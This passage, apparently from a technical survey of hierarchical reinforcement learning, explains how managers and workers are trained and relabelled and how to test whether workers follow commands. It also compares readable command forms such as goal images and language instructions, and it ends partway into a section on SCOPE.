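*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) uses a simpler repair in Hierarchical Actor-Critic, the system in which Dwiel and colleagues later tested different goal spaces. When a command ends, the program replaces it in the record with the state the agent reached, so "reach cell 7" becomes "reach cell 4". The manager's recorded reward is 0 if the agent achieved the task's goal and −1 otherwise, whatever route the worker took. A perfect worker told to reach cell 4 would have produced the same record, so the record stays valid as the real worker changes.

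In the corridor example, both methods store the same command, but they differ when the current worker makes a consistent mistake. Suppose it always stops one cell short, so it walks two cells when given the command "+3". HIRO stores "+3" because that command gets the current worker to cell 4, and it will have to revise the stored command once the worker improves. Hierarchical Actor-Critic stores "reach 4", although the current worker would stop at cell 3 if given that command. Levy and colleagues argue that HIRO's manager may have to wait until the worker's behavior stabilizes before it can learn anything useful.

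The relabelled records in Hierarchical Actor-Critic contain only states that the worker reached in time, so the manager gets no evidence about more distant targets and may overrate them. The method therefore tests some of the manager's commands. During a test, the worker follows its policy without its usual random exploration. If it misses the target, the manager receives a penalty equal to the time limit in steps, such as −5 for a five-step command. Performance was worse without these tests, and also when the manager was penalised for every miss, including those that random exploration may have caused.

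In grid worlds and simulated robot tasks, Hierarchical Actor-Critic agents with three levels learned better than those with two, which learned better than flat agents. The two-level version also clearly outperformed HIRO at swinging up a pendulum, moving a robot arm and walking an ant to a target. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the manager's relabelling, because Hierarchical Actor-Critic also rewrites the goals in its records so that every sequence of actions counts as reaching some goal, which HIRO doesn't do.

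*Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compares the relabelling rules more directly, on the U-shaped Ant Maze. Both rules led to faster learning than no relabelling, and HIRO's did better than Hierarchical Actor-Critic's. The comparison used one maze and about five runs per method, so it is weak evidence for preferring HIRO's rule elsewhere.

### Targets the worker cannot reach

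Relabelling corrects the manager's records but doesn't stop it from issuing commands the worker can't carry out. From cell 2, a five-step command of "+8" produces the same walk to cell 7 as "+5" and earns the same task reward, so the reward doesn't train the manager to prefer "+5". But a person who reads "+8" will expect the agent to end up at cell 10.

The worker's reward does distinguish the two commands, because the worker's distances from the target add up to 10 under "+5" and 25 under "+8". *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues, 2019) adds a small multiple λ of the worker's reward to the manager's objective. With λ = 0.01, "+5" is worth 0.15 more than "+8". The extra term also helps distinguish a bad target from a good one that the worker failed to reach, since either can earn the manager little reward.

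On Ant Gather, this change raised the best score from 3.04 to 4.10. It also made the worker's behaviour change less from the manager's point of view, which eased the moving-worker problem. The weight λ has to stay small, though, because the worker loses no reward by following a command to stay put, and a manager that gives too much weight to the worker's reward could end up issuing such commands. In the experiments, large values of λ slowed learning or stopped it.

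Another remedy is to limit the manager to nearby targets. The HRAC system allows only states that the agent can reach within k steps. With k = 5, a manager at cell 2 could name cells 0 to 7 but not cell 10. This requires estimating the distance between states, which *DHP* (Sharma, Hoffmann and Namboodiri, 2025) argues is hard to learn. If the agent often wanders in circles between two neighbouring cells, the distance estimated from its records will be too large. If no route connects two states, there is no sensible distance to learn.

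Discrete Hierarchical Planning (DHP) instead uses a yes-or-no test of whether the worker can reach a target. It places the worker at the starting state in a learned world model, gives it the target and lets it act for K simulated steps. The target counts as reachable if the final state is similar enough to it.

The manager uses this check to plan by division. It proposes a state between the start and the goal, then divides each half again until the worker can manage every piece. A reachable piece earns a reward of 1. An unreachable piece earns nothing itself and passes up the return from its own two halves, discounted by γ. The return for a division is the lower of the values of its two halves:

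G = min(R₁ + γG₁, R₂ + γG₂)

Suppose the agent has to get from cell 0 to cell 10, the worker can cover up to five cells, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Dividing the task at cell 5 leaves two reachable parts, so the return is 1. Dividing it at cell 3 leaves a second part of seven cells, which the manager has to divide again, so the return is 0.9. If the manager chooses cell 0 as the dividing point, the first part is trivially reachable but the second is the whole original task. Adding the two parts' rewards would reward the manager for this useless division, whereas taking their minimum does not. The discount favours plans with fewer rounds of division.

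When the agent acts, it needs only the first piece of the plan, so it keeps dividing the nearest part until it finds a target that the worker can reach. At this stage it replaces the simulation with a check that takes less computation, using a network that has learned which states lie K steps apart. In an environment with 25 rooms and image observations, Sharma and colleagues report a significantly higher success rate and shorter episodes than earlier methods. The check is still as reliable only as the world model, and its results change as the worker improves.

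### Rewarding predictable targets

A reachable target can still be a poor choice if the worker reaches it only some of the time. In *S3* (Stable Subgoal Selection, July 2026), Srivastava and Jerath give the example of a narrow doorway and a nearby hallway junction. The worker can reach both, but it reaches only the junction reliably. Their system gives the manager an extra reward for choosing targets with predictable results.

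A separate network learns to predict where the agent will be when a command ends. It can represent several outcomes, such as "through the doorway" and "stuck in front of it", each with its own probability. The measure of uncertainty is the total variance of the predicted final state. The variance is 1.5², or 2.25, if the worker ends at cell 7 half the time and at cell 4 the other half, and 0 if it always ends at cell 4.

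In the published algorithm, the manager's reward for a command is the task reward, minus β times the variance for that command, plus β times the variance for the previous one. With β = 0.1, the uncertain command above lowers the manager's reward by 0.225, and the same amount is added to its reward for the next command. Because the penalties largely cancel over an episode, they are meant to guide learning without changing which policy is best.

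Srivastava and Jerath compared S3 with HIRO and HRAC after five million training steps, averaging five runs.

| Task | S3 | HIRO | HRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Maze | 83% | 79% | 83% |
| Ant Push | 19% | 13% | 18% |
| Ant Fall | 37% | 6% | 0% |

S3's only clear gain is on Ant Fall, where a small error in placing the block can make the task impossible. But HIRO scores far below the 66% that Nachum and colleagues reported for that task, and on Ant Push it scores 13% against their 92%. The shorter training may explain part of this. Srivastava and Jerath also describe HIRO's relabelling as storing the state that the agent reached, which is Hierarchical Actor-Critic's rule, so their version of HIRO may differ from the original. The results support rewarding predictability when mistakes are irreversible, but they don't establish that S3 is better than a well-tuned HIRO.

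Of the five command lengths tested on Ant Maze, ten steps gave the shortest routes, and learning became unstable at 50 steps or more.

### Learning both levels from recorded data

The moving-worker problem largely disappears when an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings, because the manager can learn from states in the recordings, whatever the worker currently does. *HIQL* (Park, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used system of this kind, Hierarchical Implicit Q-Learning.

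HIQL first learns a single value function V(s, g), which estimates how good state s is as a starting point for reaching goal g. With a reward of −1 for every step before the goal and no discounting, V is minus the number of steps needed. HIQL then extracts both policies from this function:

- The manager learns to predict the state that came k steps later in a recording. Each example has the weight exp(β[V(sₜ₊ₖ, g) − V(sₜ, g)]), so stretches that made progress towards the final goal count for more.
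- The worker learns to imitate the recorded action. Its weight is exp(β[V(sₜ₊₁, sₜ₊ₖ) − V(sₜ, sₜ₊ₖ)]), which measures the progress of one step towards the state k steps ahead.

With β = 0.5, a stretch that gets five cells closer to the goal counts about 12 times as much as one that makes no progress. Neither rule involves the other policy, so training one can't affect the training of the other. Only the worker's training requires the actions the recorded agent took. With the action labels removed from three-quarters of the recordings, success in a large maze stayed at about 88%, but in an even larger one it fell from 53% to 38%.

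The hierarchy has another advantage here, which Park and colleagues explain with a longer corridor. Suppose the goal is 50 cells to the right, and each estimate of V has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the true value. A flat policy compares the two neighboring cells, whose true values are −49 and −51. These values differ by 2, but the error in the estimated difference has a standard deviation of about 7.1, so the policy picks the wrong direction 39% of the time.

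When the manager compares targets seven cells to either side, their true values are −43 and −57. The difference is now 14 and the error is still about 7.1, so the manager chooses wrongly only 2.5% of the time. The worker compares neighbouring cells for a target seven cells away. Their true values are −6 and −8 and the error is 1, so the worker chooses wrongly 2.3% of the time. Even if every mistake at either level leads to a wrong move, the hierarchy errs less than 5% of the time with the same value function.

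This calculation assumes that errors in different states are independent, which may not hold for a neural network that gives similar states similar values. HIQL still did better than a flat policy in experiments. In unfamiliar mazes with distant goals, it chose the correct action 60% of the time, compared with 48% for the flat policy. In one large ant maze, it succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 51%. However, the value function can't distinguish good decisions from good luck, so in an unpredictable environment the manager could choose a subgoal that the recorded agent reached only by chance.

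HIQL's manager usually outputs a learned code for the target state instead of the state itself. Park and colleagues prove that a code is sufficient for choosing actions if it depends only on the goal and can reproduce the value from every state. But in their experiments, the code also depends on the current state. This allows the left-or-right ambiguity that Hyeon and colleagues identified. Their jointly trained code is a direct alternative to HIQL's.

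### Removing the hierarchy after training

In *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, Zhou and Kao (2025) asked whether the benefits of HIQL require a manager. They first trained a flat policy with the clearer signal, judging each action by its progress towards a nearby target that a manager had proposed. In a large ant maze, this raised success from 16% to 55%, but HIQL reached 90%, so the clearer signal accounted for only about half of the gap.

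They attribute the rest to the data. A recorded action is usually a good way to reach the state that followed a few steps later, because the agent did get there. It is much less likely to be a good way to reach a distant goal or a target a manager has imagined. HIQL's worker trains only on nearby states from the recordings, so it sees many more examples of good actions.

Their method, SAW (Subgoal Advantage-Weighted Policy Bootstrapping), keeps this advantage without a manager. It trains a short-range worker much as HIQL does. It then trains a flat policy, which receives only the final goal, to imitate what the worker would do if its goal were a nearby state from the recordings. States closer to the final goal get more weight. The flat policy also learns directly from the value function, and after training it acts without the worker.

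| Task | HIQL | SAW |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze | 91% | 90% |
| Ant, giant maze | 65% | 73% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 49% | 46% |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 12% | 35% |
| Robot arm, two cubes | 6% | 40% |
| Robot arm, drawers, windows and buttons | 38% | 63% |
| Ant, large maze, camera images | 53% | 82% |
| Robot arm, two cubes, camera images | 39% | 40% |

Part of HIQL's difficulty in the giant mazes seems to come from the codes its manager sends as commands. When Zhou and Kao had the manager predict full states instead, it learned nothing useful. When they gave SAW's short-range worker HIQL's codes instead of full states, it performed worse. The codes make the manager's job possible but leave out something the worker needs. On the two-cube task without images, an ordinary flat method also scored 40%, so the hierarchy only hurt performance there.

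A SAW agent has no intermediate targets for a person to read or change while it is running. In the large mazes without camera images, a designer who wants such targets can keep the manager without lowering the success rate. In the humanoid's giant maze, keeping the manager lowers the success rate by 23 percentage points, and HIQL's targets are learned codes that someone would still have to translate.

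## Testing what the worker has learned

A hierarchy can score well on its task even if the worker ignores the manager. If the corridor's reward is always at cell 10, a worker that walks right under every command will succeed every time.

Something similar happens with vision-language-action models, which can serve as workers for a manager that writes instructions in plain language. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained one on camera images without the instructions. It succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 simulated tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with instructions. They repeated the comparison on the four task groups of LIBERO, a simulated robot benchmark.

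| LIBERO task group | Trained with instructions | Trained without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the Spatial, Object and Long groups, each scene comes with a single task, so the image is enough. In the Goal group, the same bowls, stove and drawer appear with several tasks, and only the instruction tells them apart. Lian and colleagues explain the difference with an inequality:

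I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side is the information that the instruction ℓ and the action a share once the image v is known. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the image is known. If every scene has only one instruction, the right side is zero, and the model cannot learn from the data to use the instruction.

### Where the benefit of hierarchy came from

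Even when commands affect the worker, a flat agent may earn the same score. In their 2019 comparison, Nachum and colleagues tested this on four tasks with the simulated ant: Ant Maze, Ant Push, Ant Block and Ant Block Maze. In the last two, the robot has to push a small block to a target.

The team trained three hierarchies for ten million steps, with five runs each: HIRO, a version of HIRO that also rewrites the worker's old goals as Hierarchical Actor-Critic does, and an options hierarchy with five workers. The goals were changes in the robot's x and y coordinates. HIRO did best, and flat agents made almost no progress.

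A manager's commands last several steps and refer to something more meaningful than joint forces. Either property could help the agent learn from its experience or collect better experience. To separate these effects, Nachum and colleagues first varied HIRO's command length independently for training and for exploration. Training on Ant Maze and Ant Push required commands longer than one step, but lengthening them further did not consistently help. Longer commands during exploration helped on every task except Ant Maze. Even when HIRO explored with a new command at every step, it often made progress where flat agents made none.

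Next they trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO. It chose joint forces directly, without a manager, but 30% of its training data came from the hierarchy's experience and 70% from its own. With suitable settings it performed about as well as the hierarchy, though slightly worse on Ant Maze. The best setting used multi-step rewards, with each update adding up the rewards from three steps instead of using just one. A flat agent with multi-step rewards but none of the hierarchy's data still made almost no progress, so the improvement came from the data.

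Finally, they tried two flat ways of exploring:

- Explore & Exploit trains one flat agent on the task reward and another to reach random goals. Every few steps, the program picks which of them acts, choosing the goal-reacher 20% of the time.
- Switching Ensemble trains five flat agents on the task reward and picks one at random every few steps.

Each method matched the hierarchy on three of the four tasks, with Explore & Exploit falling short on Ant Block Maze and Switching Ensemble on Ant Push. Nachum and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit of hierarchy came from exploration. Using separate networks for separate policies also helped, both in HIRO and in the flat methods.

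A hierarchy's score on such tasks is therefore weak evidence that its worker has learned a useful set of behaviours. But the study covered only one simulated robot, fixed-length commands and hand-picked position goals. It also didn't test transfer to new tasks, where a good set of behaviours might matter most.

A much longer experiment supports the same conclusion. Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (*Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, 2026) trained agents for 40 billion steps on NetHack, a dungeon game that takes people tens of thousands of turns to win. In the hierarchical agent, the manager sets the weights of five rewards for achievements such as exploring the map, eating and finding better armour, and the worker maximises the weighted sum. This agent learned more slowly than the others at first but overtook them after about five billion steps.

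Changing the manager's discount factor had little effect, and with a factor close to 0.99 the hierarchy still beat a flat agent with a factor of 0.9995. If the manager helped by planning far ahead, a more far-sighted manager should have done better. Matthews and colleagues think exploration is the more likely explanation for the hierarchy's advantage, though they did not train a shadow agent to check.

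Other results narrow the finding. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) studied tasks in which it is hard to tell which decisions led to the reward. Flat agents got stuck even with helpful extra rewards, and a hierarchy trained only on the task reward did no better. The best agent needed both the hierarchy and useful rewards for its options. Zhou and Kao point out that HIQL beats flat methods in mazes when it learns from fixed recordings, without exploring. HIQL also learns its value function from one-step rewards, so neither exploration nor multi-step rewards can explain that advantage.

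### One command from many starts

To find out what the worker has learned, a designer has to test it directly. A simple way to begin is to fix one command, start the worker in many different states and map where it ends up. For well-trained corridor workers and five-step commands, part of the map looks like this:

| Command | From cell 0 | From cell 2 | From cell 5 | From cell 8 | From cell 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
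| "reach 5" | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| "+3" | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| "go right" | 5 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A tester who always started the worker at cell 2 could not tell "reach 5" from "+3". One who started it only at cells 8 and 10 might conclude that both "+3" and "go right" mean "reach 10". Vezhnevets and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they made fixed-goal maps for *Seaquest*. A wider range of starts would have helped to show whether those goals stood for places or directions.

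### Swapping the commands

A worker that walks to cell 5 under every command would also produce the "reach 5" row. The tester therefore has to keep the starting state the same, change the command and see whether the behaviour changes.

Records of normal operation can't replace this test. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of agents to play simple games in which they could send each other messages. Sometimes an agent's messages predicted its own next action but had no effect on the other agent. The same can happen in a hierarchy. The manager and the worker usually both observe the state, so the manager may issue "go right" exactly where the worker would go right anyway.

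In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) ran a swap test on π0.5, a vision-language-action model. The model succeeded 93.8% of the time on 40 original LIBERO tasks, but only 21.4% of the time on 59 new tasks that kept the scenes and changed the instructions. It succeeded 29.3% of the time when the new instruction named a different object to pick up, and failed all 260 attempts when the instruction named a different place to put the object.

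In such a test, if a scene has k equally frequent tasks, a worker that ignores the instruction can succeed at most 1/k of the time, or 25% with four tasks.

A low score could mean that the model followed the new instruction but lacked the skill to carry it out, so the tester also has to look at what the model did instead. In a similar test, *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that models nearly always performed the original action on the original object. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) replaced the instruction with random letters and saw almost the same movement as before. Both results suggest that the models ignored the instruction. Extra training on one new task raised the success rate of Hou and Zhao's model from under 4% to 90%, but training on a set of five raised it only from 0% to 28%.

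Some models respond to parts of their instructions. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff (2026) altered instructions and traced the effects through the networks that generate actions. In the model GR00T N1.7, changing the direction in an instruction had some of the largest effects.

When commands are lists of numbers, a tester can send the worker many random commands in the same state and compare the resulting actions. *Leveraging Demonstrations with Latent Space Priors* (2022) did this with two workers for a simulated body. One worker, CoMic, produced similar actions for very different commands. Managers that used CoMic learned faster at first but ended with lower scores, which fits the idea that they had less control.

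The tester should choose commands that ought to produce different behaviour. From cell 2, "reach 5" and "go right" call for the same first three steps.

### How far the worker misses

For a target state, the tester can measure the miss distance, which is how far from the target the worker ends. The targets should include some that the manager never used, because someone may want to send the agent to one of them. Suppose the manager has only named cells 3 to 7, and the worker has never learned to leave that stretch. Starting at cell 5, it reaches all five of those targets. But when the target is cell 8, 9 or 10, it stops at cell 7 and misses by 1, 2 or 3 cells, and it misses the three cells on the left by the same distances. Over all eleven cells, it reaches 45% of the targets and its average miss distance is 1.1 cells.

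*Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2022) measures success coverage, the share of all valid goals that a policy can achieve. To estimate it, the researchers divide the goal space into a grid and draw 30 goals from each part, so regions that training neglected still count.

The training reward is a poor measure of what the worker has learned. *Hierarchical Skills for Efficient Exploration* reports that the reward did not show what fraction of goals the worker could reach reliably, so the researchers trained a separate network to predict success on random goals. Some of those goals were impossible because the program drew targets from a box, while the positions that the robot's feet could reach formed roughly a half-moon. A tester should count impossible targets separately, because they lower the score however good the worker is.

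Miss distance covers only the features in the goal, so the tester should also record anything else that matters, such as whether the cup is still full.

### How much a command tells about the outcome

A skill number has no target to miss, so the tester measures how widely its end states are spread. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *The Termination Critic*, use entropy for this:

H(X | o) = −Σ p(x | o) log₂ p(x | o)

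Here p(x | o) is the probability that option o ends in state x. The entropy is zero if the option always ends in the same state, and it grows as the end states become more varied.

Harutyunyan and colleagues measure the entropy of end states pooled from all starts. From any single cell, "go right" always ends in the same place, so its entropy is zero. Over all eleven starts, it ends once at each of cells 5 to 9 and six times at cell 10, which gives an entropy of about 2 bits. "Reach 5" still has an entropy of zero. A wide spread makes a command harder to plan with, even when the worker follows it perfectly, as it did with "go right". In tests on the four-room grid, planning generally got faster as the options' end states became more predictable.

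A narrow spread isn't enough either, because every skill might end in the same place. If one option leads to one state and two others both lead to another, Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, count two distinct options instead of three. Mutual information, which DIAYN uses to reward skills that are easy to tell apart, takes account of both the spread of each command and the overlap between commands. Here it measures how much the command C reduces uncertainty about the end state X:

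I(X; C) = H(X) − H(X | C)

Suppose a building has two rooms and the manager has one command for each, which it issues equally often. In 100 trials of each command, the agent ends in that command's room 90 times and in the other room 10 times. Overall it ends in each room half the time, so H(X) is 1 bit. The uncertainty that remains is

H(X | C) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

The command therefore carries about 0.53 bits of information about the outcome. Perfectly reliable commands would carry 1 bit. After collapse, the agent might end in each room half the time under either command. Then H(X | C) is also 1 bit, and the command carries no information. The command also carries no information if the agent always goes to the left room, because both entropies are then zero.

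The calculation doesn't measure whether the outcome matches the label. If "left room" led to the right room 90 times in 100 and "right room" led to the left room just as often, the command would still carry 0.53 bits of information about the outcome. A tester has to compare labels with outcomes separately, and has to ask human readers what they expect each label to lead to.

The score also depends on how often the manager uses each command. If it issued one of the two commands 99% of the time, the same worker would score only about 0.02 bits. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. Choosing all of them equally often gives about 0.05 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), while choosing the action with the different effect half the time gives 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

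Pooling trials with different starts can completely hide a command's effect. Suppose "switch" sends the agent to the other room, "stay" keeps it where it is, and half the trials start in each room. The agent then ends in each room half the time under either command, so the pooled information between command and final room is zero, even though the worker obeys perfectly. The information is 1 bit when calculated separately for each starting room. Lowe and colleagues criticise an earlier measure of communication for this kind of averaging.

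Small samples cause the opposite error. If a worker chooses between two rooms at random and the tester tries each of two commands once, the trials end in different rooms half the time, and the commands then appear to carry a full bit of information.

### Scoring the manager and the worker separately

When the whole agent fails, the manager may have chosen a bad target, or the worker may have failed to reach a good one. A tester can separate these causes by replacing one level with something more reliable.

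In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) added a high-level planner to an existing flat planner, which they kept unchanged as the low level. On PushT, the block-pushing task, with goals 50 steps away, the hierarchy succeeded 38.7% of the time, compared with 52.7% for the flat planner alone. When they replaced the high-level planner's targets with targets from recorded runs, success rose to 73.3%. The low level could therefore use good targets, but the high level was supplying poor ones.

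The high-level search had favoured plans whose predicted final state was close to the goal, even when the first target was unrealistic. Keeping the search close to recorded behaviour raised success to 48.7%. Also having the agent follow a fixed series of targets, instead of replanning, raised it to 64.0%. With goals 75 steps away, however, the agent did worse with a fixed series than with replanning, because it could not correct an inaccurate plan.

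*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) instead replaced the worker with a hand-written program that used the simulator's internal data to carry out short commands almost perfectly. With the full manager, the system succeeded about 95% of the time on a set of long tasks. Even with this worker, removing parts of the manager, such as its memory or its description of the scene, could reduce success to nearly zero.

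In other systems the worker is the weak point. *LADDER* (2026), a benchmark for long robot tasks, attributes an unfinished subgoal to the manager if a decision by the manager made the failure final, and otherwise classifies the failure by what happened to the object. Among systems with learned workers that checked whether subgoals were complete, few failures came from the manager. The worker used up most of its time moving aimlessly while trying to reach the object, so better commands would probably have prevented few of these failures.

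## Making the manager's commands readable

A tester can find out what a command does by issuing it many times, but someone watching the agent at work would rather read each command as the manager issues it. Researchers disagree about which form of command is easier to read. Comparing the two frameworks, Murphy writes that each option has "a nameable skill", while subgoals may be more abstract, such as latent vectors. Vezhnevets and colleagues, by contrast, describe a "meaningful and explicit goal" from the manager as a key difference between Feudal Networks and options.

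Using options or feudal methods does not by itself make a manager's commands readable. The hallway options in the four-room grid are easy to name, but an option learned by the option-critic may have only a number. *Learning Abstract Options* (2018) says the two frameworks differ in emphasis, with options focused on choosing among skills and feudal methods on achieving certain kinds of states.

A readable command has to use terms that people know, such as coordinates or words, and training has to tie it to what those terms describe. Training ties a Feudal Network's goals to the agent's movement, but the goals have no named coordinates, which makes them hard to read. A designer who watched option 3 a few times could label it "go to the door", but training hasn't tied the option to the door, so the label might be wrong from another starting point.

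| Command | What a person sees | What ties it to behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Hallway option | The name of a hallway | The option always ends there |
| Option-critic option | A number | Only the task reward |
| HIRO goal | Changes in body position and joints | A reward for closeness to the target |
| Feudal Network goal | A direction in a space without named axes | A reward for moving that way, mixed with the task reward |

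Sets of states defined by limits on position and velocity, like those GARA learns, can meet both conditions when the state has only a few features. Camera images contain thousands of numbers, so researchers have looked for other ways to make commands readable.

### Goal images in Director

Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, introduced Director, an agent whose target states people can view as pictures. It works in four steps:

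1. A world model compresses what the agent has observed into a latent state of 1,024 numbers. It also learns to reconstruct the camera image from those numbers.
2. A second network, the goal autoencoder, compresses the latent state into a code with eight positions, each of which can take eight values. It learns to turn the code back into the original 1,024 numbers.
3. Every eight steps, the manager chooses a code, and the autoencoder expands it into a target latent state g.
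4. The worker receives g and earns reward for making the current latent state resemble it.

Nobody could read the 8⁸ (about 16.8 million) possible codes directly. But the worker's target, g, is in the same space as the world model's latent states, so the network that reconstructs camera images can also produce an image of the target. The agent doesn't use this image, which is only for people to look at.

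The worker's reward is

r = (g/m) · (s/m)

where s is the new latent state and m is the length of g or s, whichever is greater. Suppose a latent state had only two numbers and the target was (3, 4), which has length 5. Reaching (3, 4) earns 1. Reaching (6, 8) earns only 0.5, although a cosine reward would still give 1. Director's goals are therefore target states, not direction goals.

The compact codes are meant to help the manager. When it had to choose all 1,024 numbers, it did surprisingly well in some environments but failed in others where rewards were sparser. With the codes, Director learned to move a simulated four-legged robot through four mazes, using only the robot's camera and body sensors. The flat agent built on the same kind of world model learned only the smallest maze.

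By default, the worker does not receive the task reward. Hafner and colleagues also tried adding it at half the weight of the goal reward, which closed the remaining performance gap to the flat agent on standard benchmarks. They concluded that the task reward mattered less than expected, since the worker had already solved many tasks by following goals alone. The default makes the goal images a more reliable guide to what the worker will do, because a worker that also earns the task reward may abandon its goal to collect it.

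### What the goal images show

In one of the mazes, the goal images showed a purple wall in the middle, then the reward object, then the brown wall behind that object. A person could read this sequence as a route. In *Crafter*, a survival game, the images showed an inventory with more wood and stone, and later a cave where the agent could find stone. At night, the images showed a small cave or an island where the agent could hide from monsters.

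Other images showed a result but not how the agent would reach it. In *Pong*, the manager set a higher score as the target. A reader can tell from this that the agent is trying to win the next point, which they could have guessed, but not how it will play.

A still image also can't show speed. For a simulated two-legged walker, the goal image showed a body leaning forward with both feet off the ground. The latent state can include velocity, and Hafner and colleagues think the manager was probably also setting a high forward speed. Someone who saw only the image might expect the walker to hold that pose.

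It can also be hard to tell which parts of a goal image matter. Director's reward worked much better than one based on plain distance, possibly because it lets a goal ignore some features by setting them to zero, while a distance reward penalizes any mismatch. But the image always shows a complete scene. In a balloon-collecting task, the worker reached the balloons in the goal image whatever the texture of the surrounding walls, so a reader who expected the walls to match too would have been wrong. Hafner and colleagues suggest adding masks so that the manager could set a target for only the relevant parts of the state.

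The manager often learned to choose the most distant goals that the worker could reach, many of them much more than eight steps away, so the images don't forecast where the agent will be when the next command arrives. In the maze, the manager set fewer intermediate goals later in training, once the worker could travel further on one command, which left a reader with fewer waypoints to follow as the agent improved.

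A goal image also doesn't show why the manager chose that goal. Director's manager maximizes the task reward plus a smaller bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Director measures how unfamiliar a state is by the goal autoencoder's reconstruction error. An image of a far corner looks the same whether the manager expected a reward there or the agent had rarely visited it. Hafner and colleagues propose using the images to audit failures afterwards, which seems sensible because an auditor can compare each target with what the agent then did.

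### Commands written as sentences

A sentence can leave out whatever doesn't matter, which is hard to do in a picture. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used sentences as the commands for a simulated agent that pushes coloured objects around. One of their instructions is phrased as a question, "There is a green sphere; are there any rubber cyan balls behind it?", and the worker has to move the objects until the answer is yes.

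A program checks whether the statement in each instruction is true of the scene. The worker earns a reward of 1 when a push makes the statement true, and nothing if it was already true. Each statement therefore stands for a large set of arrangements. *A note on goal-based hierarchical RL* (Murphy, 2026) extends this idea to agents that can't observe the whole state. A goal can then be a statement whose truth a learned model estimates from the agent's observations. Even a clear command could end too early if that estimate was wrong.

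Random pushes rarely make a particular sentence true, and there is no obvious measure of how close the worker came. Jiang and colleagues solved this with a form of relabelling. Suppose the instruction was to put a red ball in front of a blue cube, but the worker pushed a green ball behind the cube. The program looks up which statements are true of the new scene and stores one of them as if it had been the instruction. The worker then learns from the attempt as a successful example of the stored instruction. This relabelling was critical for good performance.

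After training the worker, they trained a manager to choose a new sentence every five pushes. The tasks were to arrange the objects so that ten pairwise relations held, to order them by colour, and to sort four objects around a fifth. The manager received a reward only when the whole arrangement was right. The hierarchy solved all three tasks and a flat agent solved two, while HIRO and the option-critic did not learn a reasonable policy.

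### Whether readable commands are harder to learn

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the worker needed sentences or would learn just as well from another code. They started with 600 instructions and paraphrased them into more than 10,000. When there were few instructions, a worker given a separate number for each one did at least as well as the language worker, but it fell behind as the list grew. A worker given the words without their order learned faster at first, then levelled off at about eight completed instructions per episode.

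The most informative comparison used a code from which a network could reconstruct every sentence perfectly, so it contained the same information as the sentence but did not preserve its structure of reusable words. For testing, the researchers held back either a random set of instructions or every instruction with the word "red" in its first half. The table gives the average number of instructions completed per episode.

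| Worker's input | Random split, training | Random split, test | "Red" split, training | "Red" split, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 21.5 | 21.5 | 20.1 | 8.1 |
| Code with the same information | 6.3 | 5.8 | 7.5 | 0.8 |

The sentences helped the worker a great deal, including with instructions it had never received, but its score fell by more than half on the new uses of "red". A person would find these instructions as easy to understand as the old ones, so the worker may fail to carry out a command that people can read easily.

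Using natural language may make the manager's job harder. *Natural Language-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Inside-out Task Language Development and Translation* (2023) compared two managers on a similar object-arranging task. One chose among natural-language instructions, as in the system of Jiang and colleagues, and the other used an artificial language the agent had learned for itself. The manager with the artificial language learned significantly faster, but both managers used a worker trained with the paper's own method, which may have favoured that language. The result fits what happened with Director, where a compact code that people can't read also made the manager's job easier. A designer could let the manager use such a code and translate it for people, but would then have to check the translation.

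### What a sentence leaves out

A reader can learn from a sentence in Jiang and colleagues' system which relation the worker should bring about next, but not which object the worker will push or what will happen to the other objects. The worker receives no penalty for breaking a relation that already holds, even in a task that requires ten relations at once, so a reader would have to watch the scene to know whether the agent was making progress.

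Jiang and colleagues argue that readable instructions make failures easier to recognize and diagnose. This is plausible for finding which level went wrong. If the instruction is sensible but the worker pushes the wrong ball, the error is in the worker. But when the instruction is odd, its wording doesn't explain why the manager chose it. The manager is a network that estimates the value of each sentence on a fixed list of 80, or 240 in a more varied version, and picks one with a high value. It doesn't compose the sentence or produce reasons for choosing it.

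The designers also supplied much of the readability. They chose the list of sentences, and their program had access to the exact position of every object. An attempt to have the manager generate its own sentences with a language model gave promising early results but ran into serious difficulties. Robots can now follow much freer instructions, including corrections from people.

### Item lists in SCOPE

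A language model can also define the commands once, before training, and is not used after that. *SCOPE* (Lu, Seshadri and Suleman, 2025) tests this in TextCraft, a text game based on crafting in *Minecraft*. The agent collects ingredients and combines them to make a particular item. Each command is a short list of items the agent should have, such as "red dye (1), white wool (1)".

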